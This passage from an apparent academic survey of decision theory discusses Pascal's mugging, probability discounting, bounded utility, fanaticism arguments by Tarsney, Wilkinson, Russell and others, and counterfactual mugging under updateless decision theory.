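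| B | 10 million units, probability 1 in 1.5 million | 9 million units, probability 1 in 1.5 million | about 12.7 |

Grouping the two prizes takes their combined probability above the threshold, so both gambles look better than the sure gain. For B this seems right, because it offers a 1 in 750,000 chance of a very large prize. But almost all of A's value comes from a single prize that the agent had resolved to ignore. The essay proposes grouping only prizes of similar size, for example those within a factor of ten of each other. Under this rule, B still beats the sure gain but A does not. The rule fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the one before, because no two are close enough in size to group. The essay has no solution for this case, but says it is doubtful that any theory can evaluate such a lottery sensibly.

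A discounter needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, since she should not ignore all the prizes in the millionaire's lottery. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure will either let tiny chances of enormous prizes dominate again, as with gamble A, or produce circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

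One procedure he considers is tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes. It works well in the millionaire's lottery, where it removes only a few of the lowest and highest prizes. It also avoids a fault in the simple rule, under which a free ticket with a one in a billion chance of a prize is no better than no ticket.

### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that discounters will run enormous risks for trivial rewards. Suppose you ignore probabilities below one in a million, and someone offers you a penny to take a 1 in 2 million risk of death. You take the penny. If you do this two million times, you have a 63% chance of dying, and if you survive you earn $20,000.

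Smith and Monton replied that we should evaluate similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seat belts. Driving a mile carries about a 1 in 500 million risk of death, which you might ignore, but the risk over a lifetime of driving is about 1 in 100. So you should adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt and not reconsider it every mile.

This reply is less convincing when different people take the risks. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If ten million systems each have a 1 in 2 million chance, firing them all gives a better than 99% chance of success. But a discounter who controls one system and ignores chances below one in a million sees no point in firing it. If she evaluates everyone's choices together, she will fire. Her decision then depends on how many other systems there are, even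 distant ones she cannot influence, and she would not fire if hers were the only one.

Discounting also conflicts with Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk from the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, so discounting implies that the shot is better for each of them. But the bullet will very probably hit somebody. Kosonen concludes that a discounter should give up Ex-Ante Pareto, which would remove a premise from the lottery argument for torture over dust specks.

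### Paying to avoid a trade

A discounter can also lose money through choices that each look sensible to her. Kosonen illustrates this with two lottery tickets. The example concerns a related view, on which an agent ignores whatever she knows will not happen, but it also applies to thresholds. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Ticket A pays $10 million for guessing all seven numbers correctly, and ticket B pays $1,000 for guessing at least five.

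| | Before the draw | After learning that at least five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| A's value to the discounter | $0 | $10,000 |
| Chance that B wins | 1 in 10,000 | certain |
| B's value to the discounter | $0.10 | $1,000 |

She owns B, and knows that if at least five of her numbers come up, someone will offer to swap it for A. She foresees that she would accept. She would then win only if all seven numbers were correct, which she now treats as impossible, so the prospect of the swap makes her ticket worthless to her. She therefore pays five cents to cancel the offer, though she could have kept B for nothing by turning the swap down. Someone who maximises expected money would value A at a dollar from the start and so welcome the swap.

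The discounter's preferences violate independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. According to this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided that the outcome is otherwise the same. She prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 million to a sure $1,000, but reverses her preference when she has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving whichever option she picks. Her overall chance of winning the $10 million is then 1 in 10 million, which is below her threshold.

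Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities violate both independence and continuity, and that each violation exposes them to losing trades. Evaluating similar choices together doesn't protect them from the money pump that exploits the independence violation. A resolute chooser could plan to refuse the losing trade and stick to her plan, just as she could plan to pay Omega, but Kosonen finds that combining resoluteness with discounting also has untenable results. How much these money pumps matter depends on whether a theory of rationality has to protect people from such unlikely sequences of offers.

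### Ignoring the outlandish

A low probability may not be what makes the mugger's offer so easy to dismiss. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, compares two offers that each cost only some pocket change:

- Mugger: a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- Moonshot: a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

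Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, so expected value cannot explain why he would walk away from the first and accept the second, as he suspects many people would. A probability threshold could separate the two offers only if it happened to fall between their probabilities, and it would still treat a long run of heads the same way as a magic spell. A fair coin has about a 1 in 10^15 chance of landing heads 50 times in a row, but nothing we believe about coins would have to be false for that to happen.

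He first proposes that an agent may ignore possible worlds that are far enough from the actual one. Since she doesn't know exactly what the actual world is like, she measures distance by how much she would have to change her best understanding of it. Snow in Los Angeles would require little change, while a working spell would overturn her beliefs about the laws of nature. A world can be far away even if most of her everyday beliefs remain true in it. If invisible goblins turned out to pull things to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but she would have been fundamentally wrong about the world.

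Kaczmarek then finds a difficulty when an agent is unsure which physical theory is true. What is ordinary under string theory, for example, may be impossible under loop quantum gravity, a rival theory of quantum gravity. Suppose the agent gives each theory a probability of one half, and an event has a distance of 1 if string theory is true and 100 if loop quantum gravity is true. Its expected distance is then 50.5. If that seems outlandish enough to ignore, she would ignore even the destruction of the world by a device in her garage, though she obviously shouldn't switch the device on.

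Averaging distances can have even stranger results. His next example has three possible events and three models of the world, and the agent may ignore anything with an expected distance above 100.

| Event | Distance in model 1 (probability 49%) | Distance in model 2 (49%) | Distance in model 3 (2%) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
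| Third | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

She may ignore the first and third events and so treat the second as certain, even though the only model that supports it has a probability of 2%.

Kaczmarek therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models of the world instead of events. An event is outlandish if it happens only in models that together have a tiny probability, and an agent may ignore outlandish events. The garage device is no longer negligible, because the agent gives string theory a probability of one half. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it can happen in the models she believes, so she must consider the warlord's offer.

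This handles both offers well, but it has some of the same problems as thresholds. If a physicist had ten million equally likely rival theories, and each predicted a different disaster from switching on the device, each disaster would be outlandish. She could ignore them all, as the discounter ignored every prize in the millionaire's lottery.

Kaczmarek also points out a problem with merely permitting people to ignore outlandish possibilities. Suppose two magical offers are equally unlikely, but one promises twice as much. An agent could ignore the larger offer, take the smaller one seriously and choose it, which is irrational. Requiring her to ignore both would prevent this, but she would then have no reason to prefer the larger offer even if both were free. He leans towards permitting people to ignore such offers rather than requiring it, partly because magic remains a real possibility.

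Martin Smith independently proposed a similar view in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. Both philosophers would test how far-fetched a possibility is, rather than how improbable. As Kaczmarek reads him, Smith would let us ignore the chance of saving the children in Moonshot, presumably because snow in Los Angeles is abnormal even though it breaks no law of nature. Kaczmarek thinks this is wrong. He also suspects that his own account handles uncertainty about what is normal better, since it covers all the models an agent takes seriously.

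His rule stops a mugger from making up for a wild story by raising the stake. If a stranger starts with a believable promise and keeps raising it, he will eventually claim more than anyone could deliver under the laws of nature, and his listener may then ignore him. The rule offers less protection against Balfour's stranger in the pub, whose story is almost certainly false, because neither the story nor the ten quadrillion future lives at stake require magic.

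## Bounded utility, fanaticism and the costs of each

An agent can refuse the mugger by bounding its utilities rather than changing its probabilities, as de Blanc suggested. This works however large a number the mugger names, but it also changes many of the agent's other choices.

### How a limit stops the mugger

Suppose an agent's utility for saving n lives is:

u(n) = n / (n + 10^10)

For everyday numbers this is almost proportional to n. Saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one, to within one part in ten million. The curve flattens only as n approaches ten billion, and it never reaches 1.

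| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 |
| 10^20 | 0.9999999999 |
| 3^^^3 | less than 1 by about 10^10/3^^^3 |

A gamble that saves lives with probability p has an expected utility below p, however many lives are at stake. Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 10^−10, so any gamble with a probability below 10^−10 is worth less. A promise with a probability of 10^−301 is worth less than even a thousandth of a life. Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat instead of a promise, so the agent's utility must also have a lower bound, as it does if n deaths have a utility of −n/(n + 10^10).

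A limit of this kind does not change the verdict on the dust specks. If the agent adds up the harms and then applies the curve to the total, the larger total is still worse, so she chooses the torture.

### Vast outcomes that look alike

With this function, saving 3^^^3 lives is worth only 10^−10 more than saving 10^20, which is also the value of the first life saved. The agent would therefore turn down a 99.9999999% chance of saving 3^^^3 people if she could save 10^20 for certain. The floor has the opposite effect, so she would choose a 99.9999999% chance of 3^^^3 deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of none over the certainty of 10^20 deaths.

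Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an example that uses only a fair coin. Heads gives you 10^10 years of happy life, and tails gives you an hour of misery. You can raise the prize to 10^80 years by adding one second to the misery. If the value of 10^10 years is already close enough to the upper bound on your utility, you should refuse, although hardly anyone would.

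They also object that a limit makes choices depend on distant places and times. Suppose n counts all the good lives ever lived, anywhere. The agent can save one life for certain or take a 10^−11 chance of saving 10^30. The certain rescue is worth ten times as much as the gamble if there are no other lives, but only a tenth as much if a trillion good lives have already been lived in another galaxy. She therefore has to know about that galaxy before she can choose, even though she can't affect it.

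The same calculation shows that the protection against muggers is weaker than it looked. If there are b good lives elsewhere, the lowest probability at which a large enough prize beats a certain rescue is about 1/(b + 10^10). An agent who believed that the universe already held 10^400 good lives would therefore give up the rescue for a 10^−301 chance of a sufficiently large prize. With that many lives, each extra one adds very little utility, and as b grows, the rescue loses value faster than the prize does.

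Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that limits on utility can lead to verdicts that are "worse than fanatical". In a case like his, with numbers chosen to suit the function above, an agent is almost sure that the universe holds 10^40 good lives but gives a 10^−18 probability to its holding only her own. She can choose an option that adds 10^60 lives if the universe holds 10^40, or one that adds a single life if it holds only hers. The first raises expected utility by about 10^−30 and the second by about 10^−28, so she should choose a tiny chance of adding one life over a near-certainty of adding 10^60.

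She could avoid these results by counting only the lives she saves herself. But then two people with the same concern for strangers might rank the same outcomes differently, just because one of them did the saving.

### The devil's 50,000 offers

The case against limits rests on more than strange examples. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives you, on your deathbed, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, you die that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

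If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. This is a spectrum argument like the one about torture and specks, with probability in place of the severity of a harm. It leads to fanaticism, which says:

For any finite sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that getting it with that probability is better than the sure good.

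If fanaticism is false, then for some sure good and some probability, no finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call fanatical theories reckless, and they call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses even a slight cut in probability, however much the prize increases. Under expected-utility theory, an agent is fanatical exactly when her utility has no upper limit.

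An agent who values years of life by the function above accepts thirteen of the devil's offers. By then she has a 98.7% chance of 10^13 years, and no number of years would persuade her to accept another 0.1% cut in that chance. Stopping there is sensible compared with dying tonight, but it is hard to say why she should accept the thirteenth offer and refuse the fourteenth.

A timid agent might reply that a slight cut in the chance of something enormous is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose a new mechanism would save 10,000, but 1% of the time that the winning ticket comes up, it fails and saves only 999. The new mechanism is surely better. The next one saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and a failure saves no one. Each change multiplies the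 main prize by ten and loses at most one life, in the unlikely case of a failure. An agent with the function above accepts the first nineteen changes but refuses the twentieth, because raising the main prize from 10^22 lives to 10^23 is worth slightly less to her than one life in that unlikely case.

### Equal chances for everyone

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) finds another argument for fanaticism more compelling, though it does not ultimately convince him. Its main premise, Anteriority, says that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives, including the same chance of never existing. The idea is close to Ex-Ante Pareto. If nobody has a reason to prefer either prospect, neither is better.

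The argument also needs transitivity and two weaker-looking premises. The first is that one prospect is better than another if its worst outcome is better than the other's best. The second is that adding enough good lives to an outcome can make it better than any given alternative.

Suppose you can improve the world in some way for certain, and that adding 1,000 good lives would improve it more. There are four equally likely states and four groups of 1,000 possible people. Everyone else's life is the same throughout.

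| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | the improvement | the improvement | the improvement | the improvement |
| Spread out | group A lives | group B lives | group C lives | group D lives |
| Bunched | all four groups live | nobody extra | nobody extra | nobody extra |

The spread-out prospect is better than the certain improvement because it adds 1,000 good lives in every state. Each possible person has the same 25% chance of living under the spread-out prospect as under the bunched one, so by Anteriority the two are equally good. By transitivity, the bunched prospect, a 25% chance of 4,000 extra lives, is better than the certain improvement. With a million states and a million groups, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion extra lives is also better, and the same construction works for any probability above zero.

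This proof does not multiply any value by a probability, and it shows exactly what an agent with bounded utility must deny. If each group has ten billion people, the function above gives the spread-out prospect a utility of 0.5 and the bunched one only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The agent therefore prefers the spread-out prospect, although no individual has any reason to, just as someone who refuses to add up specks must prefer one of the coin tosses that affect Ann and Bob.

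### When the outcomes never run out

Tarsney then shows that these premises contradict one another when a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. In a version with simple numbers, the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A good life adds 1 to the value of the world and a bad life subtracts 1.

| Group | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | good | bad | bad | bad |
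| 2 people | – | good | bad | bad |
| 4 people | – | – | good | bad |
| 8 people | – | – | – | good |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The table continues forever in both directions, and each new group is just large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Swapping "good" and "bad" everywhere gives a second prospect, in which every total is −1. The first prospect is certain to turn out better than the second. But each state is as likely as all the later states together, so in both prospects everyone who might exist is as likely to have a good life as a bad one. By Anteriority, the two prospects are equally good.

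A defender of fanaticism can restrict one of the premises to prospects with finitely many outcomes, since the four-state argument needs only that restricted version. Tarsney takes the contradiction as a sign that Anteriority was a mistake. Applying it requires matching each person in one possible world with the same person in another, and he doubts that any such matching is real enough to matter morally.

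Tarsney also offers a case with only two states. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft. Each will work only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, we are probably alone. Everyone's chances are the same whichever craft we build, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second, because intelligent life will then very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true.

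Many people will share that preference, yet it depends on distant aliens whom we cannot affect, which is the feature Beckstead and Thomas count against bounded utility. So this dependence looks absurd when whether to rescue someone depends on a dead galaxy, but quite natural when the survival of all intelligent life is at stake.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) accepts the fanatical conclusion, arguing mainly that every way of avoiding it is worse. His leading example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny probability of supporting infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson concedes that funding the research seems wrong, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one of the experiments he cites,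 people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

One drawback of bounded utility is that preferences can change with scale. Someone with the utility function above prefers a 60% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but she prefers the certain rescue if the number of people in each option is multiplied by a trillion. Wilkinson thinks that if every life is worth the same, the scale should make no difference. An agent can reject fanaticism and still have the same preferences at every scale, but then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than even the most trivial gain at the higher one.

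His next argument adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. Similarly, a discovery about past lives can reverse the choice that an agent with the utility function above makes between a certain rescue and a gamble.

An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this by requiring that adding a fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking. Wilkinson answers that her uncertainty about Egypt then creates a problem for her. Suppose she thinks saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of any prize. For any target total value of the world, only the rescue reaches it if Egypt's value falls short by less than one life and the gamble fails. Only the gamble reaches it if Egypt's value falls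 further short, the gamble wins, and the prize makes up the difference. If her uncertainty about Egypt is broad enough and has the right shape, the gamble is always at least as likely to be the only one to reach the target as the rescue is. In his example, the middle half of her probability distribution must span at least 2,000 lives.

The gamble is then at least as likely to reach each target, and more likely to reach some. That makes it better under Stochastic Dominance, a principle few decision theorists reject. So she must prefer the gamble while she is unsure about Egypt, although she would not prefer it if she knew.

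Wilkinson's last argument concerns the Indus Valley, whose Bronze Age civilisation archaeologists understand less well. The agent could spend years finding out how good life was there. She already knows that, whatever she finds, she will no longer think the gamble better than the certain rescue, yet she must prefer the gamble until she has done the research. Wilkinson calls this deeply irrational. An agent with bounded utility avoids this problem, because if she would choose the rescue after every possible discovery, she also chooses it beforehand. However, she faces the harsher Egyptian objection.

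### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the principles behind these arguments also rule out fanaticism. Wilkinson relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another whatever you learned, it is not better now. This causes trouble for the fanatic when she compares two independent St Petersburg games for lives. The first saves 2, 4, 8 or more people with the usual probabilities, and the second always saves one more than the first would on the same number of tosses. The second is better by Stochastic Dominance. But it is certain to save only a finite number of people, and a fanatic who maximises the expected number of lives saved prefers the first game to saving any finite number. So whatever she learned about the second game's result, she would not judge it better than the first, and Wilkinson's principle implies that it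 is not better now. This contradicts Stochastic Dominance, so the fanatic faces her own version of the Indus Valley problem.

Beckstead and Thomas's complaint about distant galaxies has a similar weakness. It relies on what Russell calls Separability, the general principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Suppose lottery W creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there.

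Russell then adds a coin toss. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, they swap. Both lotteries still have the right probabilities, but in every state X and Y together create as many lives as two copies of W, so the pair that was supposed to be worse has the same result as the other.

Weaker versions of both principles, such as separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes, are consistent with fanaticism and still support it. Russell finds it hard to see why anyone who has given up the general principle should trust the restricted one. He does not decide whether fanaticism is true.

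He also shows how hard it is to limit utility and still avoid the Egyptian objection. The utility function −2^−n, where n is the number of happy lives, never rises above zero. Adding k lives to every outcome divides every expected utility by 2^k, so rankings stay the same. But if bad lives count as negative numbers, the function has no lower limit, and a 10^−301 chance of 1,000 bad lives is slightly worse than one bad life for certain. An agent with this function can dismiss the promises of Bostrom's mugger but is even more vulnerable to the threats of Yudkowsky's.

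Another option in Russell's paper is to add together two bounded utilities, one for our part of the universe and one for everywhere else. This fully satisfies Separability. However, once life elsewhere is good enough, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here.

### A lottery better than anything it can pay

A fanatic can always construct a lottery, like the St Petersburg game, that she prefers to each of its possible outcomes. In his own objection to fanaticism, Tarsney uses this preference to build a sequence of choices that leaves her worse off for certain.

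Suppose an agent maximises the expected number of lives saved, and three tickets are available. If the first tails comes up on toss n of a blue coin, ticket A saves 2^(n+2) people and ticket B saves half as many. If the first tails comes up on toss n of a green coin, ticket C saves 2^n people. If she takes ticket A, she will see the blue result and may then swap her ticket for C before anyone tosses the green coin.

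She knows she will swap, because ticket C has an infinite expectation and her blue result will be finite. Choosing A therefore means ending up with C, which is worse than B. So she takes B, and saves half as many people as she would have by taking A and keeping it.

A resolute chooser would take ticket A and keep it. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan should override what a rational person now prefers. A fanatic could also follow Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in saying that her only misfortune is that she cannot bind herself. Tarsney regards this as her best reply but still counts the loss heavily against her.

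### Going round in circles

Bounded utility avoids that trap, but Tarsney argues that it does not give opponents of fanaticism everything they want, because real long shots rarely look like the mugger's offer. A vote slightly raises the chance a candidate already has of winning, and a donation might slightly raise the chance humanity already has of surviving the century. Someone who objects to chasing tiny probabilities will presumably also object to chasing tiny changes in probability.

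The general form of anti-fanaticism is therefore that, for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, making the improvement for certain is better than shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney proves that this leads to a circular ranking. The table uses a probability threshold of 25% to keep the example short, and its numbers show how many times someone has made the improvement.

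| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one improvement in every state and then removes four in a single state, which moves 25% of the probability from the better outcome to the worse one. The general anti-fanatic must prefer every row to the one above it. After four steps she is back at the first prospect, so she prefers it to itself. With a threshold of one in a million, the cycle takes a million steps, which makes her harder to exploit but her preferences no more coherent.

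The only other assumptions are that there is no best possible outcome and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain. Rankings by expected utility are never cyclic, so an agent with bounded utility can be a general anti-fanatic only if she denies one of these assumptions.

With the function above, she takes some gambles that most people would call long shots. Suppose 10^11 good lives lie in the past, and humanity has a 90% chance of a future with 10^20 more. She can either save 1,000 people for certain or raise the chance of that future by one in a million. Saving the thousand makes almost no difference to her if the future goes well, and adds less than 10^−9 to her utility even if it doesn't. Raising the chance is worth about 1,000 times as much to her, so she chooses that.

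Barrett prefers a rule that ignores tiny probabilities of making a large difference, compared with what would have happened anyway. This gives the intuitive answer in such cases. But if the agent treats each row of the table as what would have happened anyway, following the rule means taking every step, and she goes round the circle too.

### A permissive middle view

Tarsney concludes that rationality forbids both complete fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism but requires nothing very specific in between. An agent may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes. She may also have no settled preference between some safe options and some long shots.

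Tarsney proposes treating preferences as a kind of intention, so that gaps in her preferences don't lead her into losses. Suppose she has no preference between saving 100 people for certain and some long shot. She turns down the 100 for the long shot, and then someone offers her 99 for certain in exchange for it. If she has no preference there either, she could accept and save one person fewer than she could have. On Tarsney's view, when she turns down the 100, she must also intend not to settle for the 99 later, so her choices fill in the gaps in her preferences over time.

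This lets her come very close to fanaticism. She can rank any finite collection of prospects exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, as long as she does not intend to do so in every case. With tickets A and C, there must be some result good enough that she has not ruled out keeping it. She cannot get as close to general anti-fanaticism, because the circle appears within a finite list of prospects.

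Tarsney thinks she has less freedom in practice than this suggests, because of background uncertainty, his term for uncertainty about value that her choice cannot affect. Wilkinson uses the same mechanism in his Egyptian argument. He treats the result as a problem for anyone who rejects fanaticism, while Tarsney accepts it as a reason to take many long shots.

He assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. Nobody knows how many people and animals have lived or how good their lives were, so the total is uncertain by at least billions of human lives. If the uncertainty also has enough probability at the extremes, a long shot with a vast prize is better than a certain rescue by Stochastic Dominance alone, provided its probability is above roughly:

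(lives saved for certain) / (spread of the background uncertainty)

The spread here is the width of the range containing the middle half of the probability. If it is a billion lives, any chance above about one in a billion of a large enough prize beats saving one person. Someone with bounded utility has to agree, because every utility function that assigns higher utility to better outcomes respects Stochastic Dominance. Tarsney thinks donations to prevent human extinction probably pass this test, but wearing full protective equipment to work every day, in case you carry an unknown pathogen that could wipe out humanity, probably does not.

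Below the threshold, Stochastic Dominance does not settle the choice, however large the prize. Tarsney cites an estimate that $3,500 can save a life, which makes the mugger's five dollars worth about 1/700 of a life. If an agent's uncertainty about the universe spans a billion lives, she has to pay only if his story has a probability above about 10^−12, so at 10^−301 she may refuse. If her uncertainty spanned 10^300 lives, however, the threshold would be about 10^−303 and she would have to pay.

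## Enormous stakes and policies combined

Pascal's mugger can sway an agent only while she thinks he might be telling the truth. But an agent who follows the updateless rule keeps weighing outcomes by their prior probabilities, so a vast prize can determine what she does even after she learns that nobody will ever receive it.

### A prize in a world that did not happen

Suppose the world in which Omega pays out had a prior probability of p and a reward of R, and in the other world Omega asks for c. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth pR − (1 − p)c and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays whenever:

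pR > (1 − p)c

A commenter on *Don't Be Pathologically Mugged*, a forum post from August 2009, gave an everyday example with unequal probabilities. An insurer asks you for $1,000 because your house is not going to burn down this year. If a fire had been coming, he would have given you $300,000, but only if you were willing to pay in the safe years. By the formula, paying is the better policy if the prior chance of a fire exceeds 1/301, or about 0.3%. Nesov objected that people buy real insurance while a fire is still possible, so they never have to act against their updated probabilities.

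The chance can be far smaller than that. Suppose, in a variant not found in Nesov's post, that Omega rolls a hundred ten-sided dice. If they had all shown zero, which had a probability of 10^−100, Omega would have saved 3^^^3 lives, provided you would give up one life on any other roll. They did not all show zero, and Omega asks you for that life. Agreeing is the better policy if the reward is more than about 10^100 lives, and 3^^^3 is far more than that. It would still be the better policy if Omega asked for the lives of all eight billion people on Earth.

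Once an agent who updates hears about the dice, she drops the 3^^^3 lives from her calculation and refuses to pay, even if her utility is unbounded. An updateless agent with unbounded utility pays, although she knows the prize does not exist.

The updating agent avoids Pascal's mugging only because Omega is perfectly honest. Suppose she thought there was a 10^−301 chance that Omega was lying about the dice and would still reward people who pay. If her utility were unbounded, she would face Pascal's mugging again, because 3^^^3 × 10^−301 lives is vastly more than one.

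### Murder for an unreal gain

In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, readers proposed versions with larger demands and larger rewards. In one, Omega asks you to murder 15 people because it might have explained how to build a friendly superintelligent AI if the coin had landed the other way. In another, Omega would have filled ten Hubble volumes, each roughly the size of the observable universe, with whatever humanity would want on reflection, but instead asks you to blow up this one. If a volume is worth V, a policy of agreeing is worth 0.5 × 10V − 0.5 × V = 4.5V before the toss, so an updateless agent should welcome the offer.

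Somebody objected that you are more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. This is a good reason to refuse if the prize is not too large. Let g be the probability that the offer is genuine, and suppose a deluded person always hears the demand and makes the sacrifice for nothing. With a fair coin, agreeing is then the better policy only if g is above 2c/(R + c). For the Hubble volumes, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%, and few people would think a voice telling them to destroy the universe was that likely to be genuine. But if Omega offered 3^^^3 lives for the 15 murders, g would only have to be above 30/3^^^3, and nobody can be sure enough of being mad to put g below that.

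Yudkowsky imagined a world full of people who regularly face such offers from Omega, and found that he felt much less uncomfortable. He concluded that some of his reluctance had been social rather than purely ethical. That may be true of him, but many people will still find it monstrous to kill for the sake of a world that does not exist. If they would pay the original $100, they need a reason to refuse here that depends on the size of the stakes.

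Bounded utility gives such a reason only when the prior chance of the reward is small. The table uses the utility function n/(n + 10^10) from the discussion of Pascal's mugging. Losses count as negative, and the reward is 3^^^3 lives in both cases.

| Agent | Hundred dice, one life demanded | Fair coin, eight billion lives demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless, unbounded utility | Pays | Pays |
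| Updateless, bounded utility | Refuses | Pays |

With the dice, the reward adds less than 10^−100 to the bounded agent's expected utility, while one life is worth about 10^−10. With the coin, the reward adds about 0.5 and the loss of eight billion people subtracts about 0.22, so she agrees to sacrifice them. She would refuse if the prior chance of the reward were below about 31%.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers letting possible worlds bargain over the agent's policy instead of giving each a fixed weight. A bargain could allow giving up $100 in one world for $10,000 in another without allowing that trade to be repeated indefinitely. One reader pointed out that the same limit should apply to a single mugging with higher stakes. Demski also asks whether a fair prior could ignore worlds that are too "greedy". This would exclude a world that demands eight billion deaths in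 another. But he admits that in a lone counterfactual mugging, the world that gains has nothing to offer the world that pays, so bargaining could work only as part of a larger set of trades. He has not worked out the details.

### No-mega with a larger reward

No-mega, the rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, can also raise its stakes. In the magic-box example, paying was the better policy only if No-mega accounted for less than 99/299, or about 0.33, of the encounters. A commenter on Nesov's post got 9/29, or about 0.31, using payoffs of 10, −1 and 10, which make the payment a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth. Both answers are close to a third because No-mega rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only when the coin lands heads.

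If No-mega's reward is N dollars, paying is better only when its share is below 4,950/(4,950 + N).

| No-mega's reward | Paying Omega is better if No-mega's share is below |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33% |
| $1 million | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 5 in a billion |
| 3^^^3 dollars | about 4,950/3^^^3 |

According to a reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a thread about updateless decision theory, an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. One reason to believe this is that a description of No-mega has to include Omega's bet as well as No-mega's response to it. If the extra part takes 100 bits, the usual complexity penalty makes No-mega about 10^30 times less probable than Omega.

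With the original payoffs, a penalty of that size easily justifies paying. But a reward of only about 5 × 10^33 dollars from No-mega would outweigh the penalty, and the short phrase "3^^^3 dollars" describes a far larger one. An updateless agent whose utility is proportional to money should then refuse Omega, even though she has met Omega and has seen no sign of No-mega. If Omega's reward rises to 3^^^^3 dollars, she should pay again.

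The problem can include other predictors, such as one commenter's MetaOmega, who rewards people who pay. An updateless agent has to include every such predictor in her prior. If her utilities are unbounded, paying and refusing may both have undefined expected utility, as de Blanc's theorem describes, in which case she can't use her rule to decide whether to hand over even $100.

*Don't Be Pathologically Mugged* describes a rival case with a hidden payoff. Omega sets you a series of well-known decision problems and secretly offers a "huge superbonus" for getting them all wrong by normal standards. You receive nothing if you would have answered that way to win the bonus. Some readers replied that an honest Omega would never hide a payoff. Others said that any method of choosing does badly in some invented problem, so we should want one that does well in the situations we are likely to meet.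 This is sensible advice for an agent with bounded utility, but an agent with unbounded utility cannot dismiss the bonus just because it is unlikely, since the bonus may be large enough to make up for that.

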